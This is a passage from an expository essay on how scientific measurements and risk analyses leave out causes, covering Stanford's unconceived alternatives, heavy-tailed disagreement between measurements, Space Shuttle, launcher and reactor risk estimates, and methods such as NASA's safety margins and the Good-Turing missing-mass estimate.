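Savage thought "something else" would usually be very improbable. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue the opposite for fundamental theories. He criticized eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out every explanation but one and conclude that the remaining one is true. In the episodes he examined, scientists became confident in a theory this way without considering all the plausible rivals. Other scientists proposed theories that the first group had never conceived, took them seriously and preferred them. Stanford calls these theories unconceived alternatives. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably have some too, and that people should use today's theories as tools for prediction without believing that they are true.

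Ruhmkorff puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best one available, the catch-all should have at least roughly the same probability as that best theory. Write P(B) for the probability of the best theory and P(C) for that of the catch-all. Even if the evidence eliminates every other theory on the list, the best theory's probability can rise only to

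P(B) / [P(B) + P(C)]

This is about one half when the two are equal. Evidence against the catch-all could push the figure higher, but it is hard to collect evidence against a theory that nobody has stated. Discovering one unconceived alternative doesn't help much either, since there may be more. Ruhmkorff notes that such a discovery might even be a reason to raise P(C), which is the opposite of Earman's shrinking reserve.

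Ruhmkorff replies to Stanford that the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives when these exist, not that any exist now. Someone who has repeatedly overlooked keys on a table has learned that he searches badly, but not that there are keys on this table. The reply identifies a real gap, because historians can recognise a missed theory only after somebody has found it, so their cases leave out the fields in which there was nothing to miss. Still, if people search badly, their failure to find a rival is weak evidence that none exists. The reply therefore weakens Stanford's reason for a high P(C) without supporting Savage's low value.

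It is also unclear which theories the argument covers. Stanford does not extend it to cases in which scientists really can list all the options. But his own examples involve scientists who wrongly thought they had listed them all, and Ruhmkorff concludes that whether a list looks complete is a poor guide to whether it is.

Evidence that a list of theories is complete might come eventually. Ruhmkorff suggests that it could consist of theories staying stable for a long time while scientists vigorously look for rivals, unpopular ideas receive funding, and different fields agree. Collecting this evidence would take generations. In the meantime, Ruhmkorff tentatively allows scientists to be more optimistic or more pessimistic about their best theories, within a range. One reason is that science might work less well if every scientist felt obliged to withhold belief, and the search that could settle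 the question depends on science working well.

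## How much models have left out

Savage expected "something else" to be very improbable, and Stanford's episodes from the history of science suggest the opposite, but neither counted how often it occurs. Counting requires a published error bar or accident probability that somebody can later compare with what happened. People have made such comparisons for laboratory measurements, rockets, nuclear reactors and groundwater models. Most of these comparisons show only the combined effect of omitted causes, misjudged causes and mistakes.

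### Measurements that disagree

The largest comparison comes from Bailey, the physicist who used the LEP trains as his example of an unknown unknown. He collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, including only quantities with at least five independent measurements and stated uncertainties. The medical results came from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools clinical trials, and the particle and nuclear physics results came from standard reference collections. Others came from interlaboratory studies, in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or an archaeological sample, without knowing one another's answers. Bailey used the first published version of each result, even if it was later retracted.

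Nobody knows the true value of most of these quantities, so Bailey compared the measurements with one another. For two results x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 80 ± 4, the results differ by 20 and the combined uncertainty is 5, so their ratio, z, is 4. If the errors follow a normal curve and the laboratories have estimated their sizes correctly, z should exceed 2 in about 5 per cent of pairs and exceed 5 in about 6 pairs in 10 million.

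| Source of the measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | Value of z that 5% of pairs exceed | Fitted ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlaboratory studies | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Fundamental physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| *Normal curve* | *4.6%* | *0.00006%* | *1.96* | *infinite* |

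The last column describes the best-fitting curve, a Student-t distribution. It resembles the normal curve in the middle but has heavier tails, and the smaller its parameter ν, the heavier they are. Far from the centre, the chance of a disagreement larger than z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, so when ν is 2, doubling z makes that chance about four times smaller. In the interlaboratory studies, 12 per cent of pairs had a z above 5 and 4.2 per cent had a z above 10. On a normal curve, a z above 10 is about 40 quadrillion times rarer than a z above 5.

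The middle of the distribution is much closer to what the error bars imply. Bailey estimated that the typical scatter of individual results was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the reported uncertainty, depending on the field. Researchers judge their ordinary errors fairly well but badly underestimate how often very large ones occur. An omitted cause could produce this pattern if it had little effect in most laboratories and a large effect in a few.

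Several simpler explanations do not fit. Leaving out results from before 2000 did not thin the tails in most fields. If every laboratory understated its uncertainty by the same factor, the curve would be wider but still normal. Selective publication could not produce such tails from normal errors, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result at five standard deviations. Bailey's explanation is that checks under changed conditions usually catch the large hidden errors. In his model, the errors they miss follow nearly a Student-t distribution, and ν is small when there are few truly independent checks.

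In some cases, researchers eventually found the cause. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value of Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but false assumption about one component. At its American counterpart, a ring that held samples in position had slipped slowly over 35 years, distorting measurements of several nuclear half-lives. Both cases resemble that of the LEP trains. But the 12 per cent is not a rate of omitted causes, because some disagreements seem to have had other explanations. The largest in the interlaboratory data was apparently a blunder, in which one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. The largest in medicine concerned fever after whooping cough vaccination. The trials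 had studied different populations and defined minor side effects differently, so both sides may have been right.

It is also not an upper limit on error, because z measures only disagreement between results. The trains at LEP shifted all four results together, which would have left z unchanged. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, which suggests shared methods or expectations. He thinks historical consistency gives only a lower bound on the tails.

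Heavy tails appear even in very careful work. The lightest tail he reports, with ν near 10, came from six national laboratories measuring physical standards such as mass and length. Even at that level of care, he expects about one result in 1,000 to be off by more than five standard uncertainties, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same laboratories analysed chemical samples, such as mercury in salmon, ν was about 2, a much heavier tail.

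### Constants that moved

Errors that several laboratories share may show up when a later method replaces an earlier one. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986, reprinted 2002) compared successive values of quantities such as the speed of light. It used a "surprise index", which Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, define as the share of new results more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result. The index would be 2 per cent if errors were normally distributed and error bars were correct, but for the physical constants it ranged from about 10 to 40 per cent.

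Henrion and Fischhoff give the example of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, so someone calculating z in 1972 would have found little wrong. More accurate measurements made since then differ from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedures.

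Their other example is an error in something the model included. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. His calculation included viscosity, so his frame was adequate and the error was in a parameter.

Alfred Cornu measured the speed of light in 1876. According to Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, he devoted at least 75 pages of his report to possible errors and published 300,400 ± 300 kilometres per second. Despite this care, his result was about two of his uncertainties above the modern value of 299,792.458. He had aimed for a precision of 0.1 per cent, argued that each source of error he considered was small enough to allow it, and quoted that target as his uncertainty.

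Forecasts of economic quantities can do worse than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe an analysis of the errors in nearly 400 projections of 1990 energy demand, which the US Department of Energy published between 1983 and 1987. In the curve fitted to the errors, almost half were more than two standard deviations out, compared with 5 per cent in a normal curve. The department gave upper and lower values without a probability, so the analysts had to assume that each range was meant to contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. Meteorologists, by contrast, forecast rain and daily temperatures with well-calibrated probabilities. They make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, advantages that people who estimate the risk of a rare accident lack.

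### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle first flew in 1981. In 1982 the consulting firm J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another analyst used the same approach with more failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment, which covered only part of the vehicle, gave 1 in 131 in 1995, and an unpublished analysis gave 1 in 234 in 1998.

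Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the knowledge gained from 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at significant points in the programme. She adjusted the latest Shuttle PRA to the Shuttle's design at each point and estimated the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12. She found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main sources. It then fell in steps after the losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

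The 1 in 12 figure also comes from a model, but the flight record allows a rough check. If every flight before Challenger's last had carried that risk, the chance of completing all 24 without a loss would have been about 12 per cent. NASA would have been somewhat lucky, but not implausibly so. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights would have been only about 2.5 per cent.

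Part of the gap between the early predictions and the retrospective figure comes from crude methods. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) tried to isolate the part that a careful analysis would still have missed. They attribute it to unknown and underappreciated (UU) risks, which are either absent from a PRA or rated far too low in it. One of the three took Hamlin's list of accident scenarios and replaced the probabilities of the two kinds that destroyed the orbiters, failure of a solid rocket motor and debris strikes during the climb, with present-day values, as if neither accident had happened. The actual risk came out at about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, and about three times before the 87th.

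Nobody carried out that detailed PRA in 1986, so the denominator of the ratio is a reconstruction. The method also removes only what the two accidents revealed. Any other Shuttle fault that never caused a loss and was never recognised is missing from both curves, so it does not affect the ratio.

### Soyuz, Atlas and Delta

Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough that their failure rate can be measured. In a longer version of the study, Benjamin and colleagues tabulate 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. In the first five launches of each system, where there were that many, 21 of 75 attempts failed, or 28 per cent. About 7 per cent of all launches failed.

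To see how each system's risk changed, the analysts counted how many launches it took to accumulate ten failures. Atlas, an American launcher, had its first ten failures in 19 flights, an initial failure rate of 53 per cent. Most of these programmes had no PRA, so the analysts had to use the failure record to infer the risk from known causes. They then compared the initial risk from all causes with that from known causes.

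| System | Initial risk from all causes ÷ initial known risk | Initial known risk ÷ mature risk | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | about 10 | about 2.0 | Developed under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War |
| Atlas | about 3 | about 1.6 | Developed under moderately strong time pressure |
| Delta | about 1 | about 1.7 | Developed from an existing rocket, Thor |

The ratios depend on the method, and other researchers who analysed the same launches in different ways got both higher and lower initial failure rates. For equipment outside spaceflight, the division between known and missing risk is even cruder. Early failure rates of some hydro-mechanical devices were up to 12 times the mature rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 to better technology, by analogy with the Shuttle, and count the remaining factor of 6 as the effect of UU risks. They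 then based a table of recommended safety margins on ratios like these.

They also found that the total risk of all four vehicles, including the Shuttle, fell at a similar rate. If P₀ is the initial risk, the risk after *n* flights is roughly

P(*n*) = P₀ e^(−0.018*n*)

which halves about every 40 flights. Their explanation is that every programme removed the cause of each failure once it had shown itself.

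Two things weaken this result. First, Hamlin says the Shuttle did not follow such a curve, because its risk fell in steps and sometimes rose. For example, when NASA changed how it applied foam to the external tank to comply with a ban on Freon, more debris struck the orbiter and the calculated risk rose by about 80 per cent. Second, Delta fits the curve too, even though almost none of its risk counts as missing. The halving therefore describes how launchers improve in general and cannot cleanly measure how fast engineers discover omissions.

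More recent launches confirm that new rockets fail more often than their PRAs predict. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) examined the first two flights of new American launchers and major new variants since 1980, including only developers with at least five earlier successes. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. They explain that a PRA typically models a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many design and installation errors. Part of the underestimate therefore comes from a choice of what to model, and that choice leads to an error when someone applies the result to the first flight.

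It is also fairly clear that PRAs tend to omit human error. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding drew on more than fifty case studies of failures and other major incidents in aerospace and similar systems. They found that human errors dominated the root causes, while many methods of analysis start from the failure rates of components. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, although no component had worn out or broken. Someone had entered a zero instead of a one in an exponent in the flight software. The staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice, and the tests used default values instead of the ones for the flight.

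### Reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one nuclear reactor operating for one year. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in the 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate.

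Benjamin and colleagues argue that the excess came from risks missing from the study's list. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a possibility the study had not considered when it estimated the chance of losing emergency cooling water. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind existing risk analyses did not cover. If only Fukushima counts as a known risk, the rate from known risks is about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction.

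Three accidents are a small sample, however. At the predicted rate, one would expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 per cent. That is reasonable evidence that the prediction was too low, but the factor of four is only a rough estimate.

Analysts also disagree about what to count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, finds eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about 1 per 1,900 reactor-years. The eight include partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and at Greifswald in East Germany, in 1989, and Raju counts the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the rate to about 1 per 2,500. Raju's separate count is right for estimating the average number of damaged cores per reactor-year, since the total counts each reactor's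 years separately too. But one tsunami damaged all three reactors, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The 1969 accident melted 50 kilograms of fuel, and it is debatable whether a PRA's "core melt" includes an event of that size.

The NRC objects to dividing accidents by reactor-years, because this assumes that all reactors are interchangeable and that none of them changes. Designs, sites and regulations vary, and operators altered many plants after Three Mile Island and in response to PRAs. The NRC considers worldwide rates too coarse for regulatory decisions, though it accepts that a large gap between these rates and the PRAs' estimates can give analysts reason to re-examine their methods.

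Restricting the comparison to American reactors avoids part of this problem but leaves very little data. From one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, the NRC calculates a 90 per cent range for the accident rate of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. Recent PRAs for 61 American reactors have a median of about 1 in 20,000, well inside that range. We therefore cannot tell from the American record whether these PRAs are right or too optimistic.

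Manufacturers claim far lower accident rates for newer designs. The French company Areva gave about one damaged core in 1.4 million reactor-years for the European Pressurised Reactor, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for a Russian design at Kudankulam. Raju started by treating all accident rates as equally probable, counted only six accidents, and calculated a probability of 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or lower. This rules out such a rate for the reactors that had operated by 2012, but the manufacturers were describing reactors with little or no operating record. Raju also allowed for exponential improvement in safety over time and reports that the conflict remains. How convincing that is depends on how much improvement one expects from the new designs.

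His argument about Fukushima is easier to accept, because it concerns the method, not the count. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, and they failed independently, the chance that 12 would fail together would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. The mistake was to assume independence, and better data on single generators would not have corrected it.

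Other evidence suggests that the inputs for individual components and events were not the main problem. According to the NRC, the component failure rates in its PRAs broadly agree with operating experience, and early PRAs overestimated how often initiating events such as power cuts would occur. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) accordingly argue that the weakness of PRAs is the absolute value of the overall figure, and recommend supplementing them with accident statistics.

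### Groundwater models

Before hydrogeologists write equations for the flow of water underground, they build a conceptual model, a description of which layers of rock carry the water, where it enters and where it leaves. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a "surprise" as new data that invalidate the prevailing conceptual model, and estimates that surprises occur in 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses.

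Bredehoeft's surprise rate measures errors in a model's frame more directly than Bailey's z or the accident rates, because it does not count badly estimated parameters. It is also the least secure of these figures. Bredehoeft calls the data limited, and someone has to judge in each case whether the new data overturned the conceptual model or only required an adjustment. A surprise also requires new data, so errors go undetected in models that nobody tests again. The true share could be below 20 per cent if analysts mainly return to models that seem to be failing, or above 30 per cent if they rarely return to any.

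### Underrated or never thought of

People had already thought of many of the things these models left out. Before Challenger, engineers knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the solid rockets could fail in the cold. Before Columbia, they knew that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore class both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. They blame overconfidence after earlier successes, as well as poor validation. For example, NASA had not adequately tested a model of foam impacts over the full range of flight conditions. Of the four kinds of omission, these are nearest to effects that people had judged negligible.

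The Shuttle's factor of five therefore mostly reflects bad judgement about named risks, not the size of the risks nobody had imagined. Benjamin and colleagues think that engineers had found most of the truly unknown risks before the first flight, because much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively. A vehicle with less familiar technology might have a different mix of misjudged and unimagined risks.

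Some omissions in reactor PRAs were larger in scope, and engineers found one of them without an accident. Early analyses concentrated on full-power operation. Around 1990 a French study showed that the risk of core damage during low-power operation and shutdown could, under some conditions, be comparable to the risk at full power. Where the two are equal, leaving out shutdown halves the estimated total risk. The analysts had neglected a state of the plant that engineers had always known about.

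The choice of cases can bias the record in either direction. Accidents attract investigations, and analysts can reconstruct what a PRA missed only after something has revealed it, so ratios from the Shuttle and from reactors that melted may exaggerate what is typical. But when a system has a serious hidden fault that hasn't yet caused an accident, its analysis appears complete. The launcher statistics are least affected because they include successful launches as well as failures, but they mostly compare early flights with later ones rather than predictions with outcomes.

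Delta is the main counterexample to any general multiplier. Its initial risk was almost entirely known, because its designers started from Thor, which failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Multiplying Delta's calculated risk by five, based on the Shuttle, would have overstated the actual risk about fivefold.

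## Putting a number on the missing part

Multiplying Delta's calculated risk by five would have been a mistake, but making no allowance for omissions amounts to multiplying by one. Researchers have proposed estimating the missing part from the record of similar machines, logs of past incidents, error rates in scientific papers, or the history of earlier error bars, and including that estimate in the result.

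### An event for unknown causes

*A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) adds an event called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree, under the same "or" as the known causes of a system's failure. This event has no branches of its own, so the analyst cannot calculate its probability from component data. Instead, the analyst starts from a belief about the system's total probability of failure and works backwards to the probability of the unknown causes.

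Let PT be the probability that the system fails from any cause, PK the probability that it fails from known causes, and PU the probability that it fails from unknown ones. If known and unknown causes are independent, then

PT = PK + PU − PK × PU

The last term removes the double counting of cases where both kinds of cause occur. Rearranging gives

PU = (PT − PK) / (1 − PK)

If a PRA puts the known risk at 0.1 and engineers believe the total is 0.3, PU is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. This is slightly more than the difference of 0.2 because some failures from unknown causes occur in systems that known causes would have destroyed anyway.

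Everett and Dezfuli defend the independence assumption by arguing that engineers have studied the known causes closely, so any causes the engineers missed are probably unrelated to them. But careless management could make both kinds of failure more likely. When they replace the single numbers with ranges, they allow for this by assuming that if PK is near the top of its range, PU is too. With PK averaging 0.1 and PT averaging 0.3, their simulation gives PU an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

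PT has to come from outside the fault tree, because the analyst doubts that the tree is complete. Everett and Dezfuli take it from experience with similar systems. For example, they think it reasonable to doubt any claim that a new launch vehicle will fail less than once in 500 launches, because launch vehicles have never become much more reliable than about one failure in 200. They add that someone with no belief about PT would have no grounds for suspecting that causes are missing.

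Experience can also show how much of the risk analyses usually find. Everett and Dezfuli call this share the completeness factor:

CA = PK / PT

In the simple plant with the unlisted flood, the PRA captured 0.00017 of the true risk of 0.00067 a year, so its completeness factor was about 25 per cent. In practice nobody knows the factor, so the analyst gives it a range and uses Bayes' theorem to combine it with the PRA's result and the prior belief about PT. If the PRA's result is 0.1 and such analyses tend to capture 30 per cent of the risk, the total is about 0.33. Their example gives the factor an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a factor of 0.2 the total would be 0.5, and with 0.4 it would be 0.25.

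An ordinary PRA in effect sets the factor to one. Everett and Dezfuli also allow values above one, for analyses that overestimate the risk.

The extra event lets the analyst learn from successful flights. Suppose that unknown causes destroy a rocket on either 20 per cent or 1 per cent of flights, and both figures seem equally likely. The probability of ten flights without a loss is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, in the first case and 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, in the second. After ten successes, the probability that the 20 per cent figure is right therefore falls from 50 to about 11 per cent. In a standard PRA, ten successes would change the risk estimate very little, because the model leaves out unknown causes.

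The weakness is that PU adds no information to PT. If the engineers lower their belief about the total from 0.3 to 0.15, PU falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If they lower it to 0.08, which is below the PRA's figure, PU becomes negative. This shows that the two judgements conflict, but not which is wrong.

### Margins from the launch record

NASA funded a more direct approach, in which Benjamin and colleagues turned their comparisons of early and later failure rates into a table of suggested margins. The first column is the ratio of unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk to known risk, so a ratio of 4 means total risk is five times the PRA's figure.

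| UU risk ÷ known risk | Kind of system | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or operating cycles of the same or an equivalent system, and a risk that has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights |
| about 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; familiar technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| about 2 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; hierarchical management; new technology | Atlas, first 75 flights |
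| about 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, as if NASA had already made its post-Columbia improvements |
| about 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; very hierarchical management; technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights |

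"New technology" here includes existing technology combined or enlarged beyond what engineers understand, and designs with tightly coupled parts. To use the table, a manager starts with the highest tolerable total risk at first flight and works out how much of it can come from known risks. If the limit is 1 in 100 and the ratio is 4, the known risk estimated in the PRA must be no more than 1 in 500.

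The categories come from research on why complex systems fail. For design, Benjamin and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that a part serving several functions can spread a fault from one subsystem to another in ways that confuse the system's operators. They also cite researchers who argued that 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster made NASA confident enough to fine-tune the design until it failed.

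The organisational factors include managers who put schedule before safety, staff who cannot easily report bad news to their superiors, and work split among suppliers without enough oversight. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one organisation's software used metric units and another's used imperial ones. Time pressure has the most direct numerical support. One method for estimating human error multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people continually have too little time.

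Benjamin and colleagues use a ratio rather than a fixed amount because fixing a known problem often prevents unknown ones. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in flight to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could show damage from micrometeoroids. But a narrow repair would lower the known risk and leave UU risk unchanged, so a fixed ratio would then give too small a margin.

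The table has six rows, but nearly all of its evidence comes from four families of launchers, and one row is a hypothetical Shuttle. Time pressure, management and new technology also varied together across these programmes, so the data cannot show how much each contributes. The Delta row gives a ratio of 1, but its source implies a ratio near 0, because almost none of Delta's initial risk was missing. Rounding up to 1 is a cautious choice. Benjamin and colleagues say that the figures are not prescriptive, and that they don't apply to a PRA that deliberately leaves out important sources of risk.

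In 2014 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked for a "healthy margin" between calculated risk and the safety limit for the agency's new Moon rocket and capsule. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) makes this general advice. It calls an assessment that covers only identified scenarios "systematically non-conservative" and states that risk estimates "must include margin factors" for UU risk, in cost, schedule and security as well as accidents. The preface describes the handbook as guidance, not a directive, so the "must" does not bind projects as a NASA requirement would. Everett and Benjamin helped write the handbook, so it is not independent support for their methods.

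Dezfuli and colleagues explain how to get a margin from a project's warning signs, such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. In one example, the known scenarios imply a cost of $2 billion at the level of risk that managers accept. Past projects with similar warning signs cost $3 billion at that level, so the margin is $1 billion. In a second example, a mission has a calculated 0.01 chance of losing its crew, and a margin of four times that raises the total to 0.05. They describe the mission as using new technology under significant time pressure, but with inclusive management that puts safety before schedule. The table of margins gives a multiple of about 2 for that category, which would make the total 0.03. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how easily the figure can shift between two documents that share authors.

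### Causes seen only once

A log of incidents can provide an estimate without a comparison to other machines. Suppose that a plant has recorded 200 incidents and that 12 of them had a cause that appears nowhere else in the log. The estimated probability that the next incident will have a cause not yet on the list is

number of causes seen exactly once / number of incidents = 12 / 200 = 6 per cent

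To see why, we can remove each incident from the log in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 199. For 12 of the 200 incidents it does not, so each of those would have surprised someone who had only the rest of the log. The share of such surprises is a natural estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a cause not yet in the log.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this estimate at Bletchley Park in the 1940s while working on German ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes the estimate's use in genetics, where it helps researchers decide how many more genomes to sequence. Linguists use it to estimate how many words a language has.

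This looks like the probability for "something else" that Barnard thought nobody could supply, but it requires the strong assumptions that the incidents are independent and all come from one unchanging process. If engineers repair every cause in the log, the next incident is certain to have a new cause, although the formula still gives 6 per cent. The rate of incidents with new causes stays the same if the repairs create no new faults. For a plant that used to have ten incidents a year, that rate is about 0.6 a year. If the plant replaces its control system, the old log provides no estimate for the new system.

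The estimate can be rough even when the process doesn't change. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the estimate's average squared error is about 0.61/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. For 200 incidents, that is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate, though the error would be smaller for many processes. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), without some restriction on the process, no method can guarantee that the error relative to the missing mass will shrink as the log grows.

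The estimate is weakest for very rare causes. If every cause in the log has occurred at least twice, the formula gives zero, yet a cause behind one incident in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 incidents. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) also points out that the estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen outcomes, not the probability of any particular one. Nor does it show how much damage an unseen outcome would do, so the 6 per cent might consist of minor leaks or include a meltdown.

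### The chance that the argument is wrong

For some dangers there is no log at all. The evidence is a scientific argument that the event is extremely unlikely, and the question is how far to trust the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound. The report's figure is then P(X | A), and the figure a decision-maker needs is

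P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, while the calculated risk adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

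Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw from how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000. Under a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They acknowledge that error rates may differ between sciences.

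A finer estimate divides the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If T, M and C are the events that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The formula assumes that arithmetic errors are independent of errors in the theory and the model. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model with 0.99 and the calculations with 0.999. The chance of a flaw is then 1.2 per cent, and the total risk in the example rises to about 12 in a million.

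An omitted cause would count as a failure of the theory or the model. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong, but not because of his arithmetic, and the model at LEP was built on sound physics but left out the railway. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues use hospital records, in which about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error. They think risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation reasonable.

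One objection is that a flaw in the calculation could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. That is correct for ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. The correction therefore matters only for extreme figures. With a calculated risk of 10 per cent, the same possible flaw would hardly change the result.

The other objection is that some chance of a flaw always remains, so the analysis can never be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces that chance. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a billion. This calculation holds only if the arguments do not share a theory, a data set or a blind spot.

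Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared could endanger humanity. The hardest input to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the safety argument fails. The total risk depends heavily on this missing number, the same one Barnard asked Savage for.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
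| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values for these inputs are unlikely to be available. Their formula shows that a reader should not accept "one in a billion" as the actual risk, but it cannot by itself justify alarm. Someone who assigns 1 in 1,000 both to the argument being flawed and to a catastrophe if it is flawed would get one in a million for any catastrophe that a physicist has declared impossible, including the end of the world during a school experiment. The second figure therefore needs a justification, such as a specific mechanism that the argument might have overlooked.

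### Wider error bars

Comparing old measurements with later, more precise ones shows how far to widen the error bar on a new measurement. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old measurements in particle and nuclear physics with much more precise recent ones. Between 15 and 30 per cent of the pairs differed by more than two of the old standard deviations, compared with 5 per cent under a normal distribution.

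He explained this with a model in which researchers underestimate their errors by a varying factor. If the reported standard deviation is Δ, the true one is *t*Δ, where *t* is at least 1. The probability of each value of *t* falls off from 1 like half of a normal curve, whose width *u* measures how overconfident the field is. When *u* is zero, the errors are normal. When *u* is 1 or more, the probability of an error larger than *x* reported standard deviations is, for *x* of 3 or more, approximately

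e^(−*x* / (0.7*u* + 0.6))

Physical measurements fitted a *u* of about 1, and so did repeated measurements of uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio. Projections of national populations and of American energy use fitted a *u* of about 3. An analyst finds the value for comparable past data, then widens the new interval to match. For a reported result of 100 ± 3, the 95 per cent interval becomes:

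| Overconfidence *u* | Half-width in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal curve) | 1.96 | 94 to 106 |
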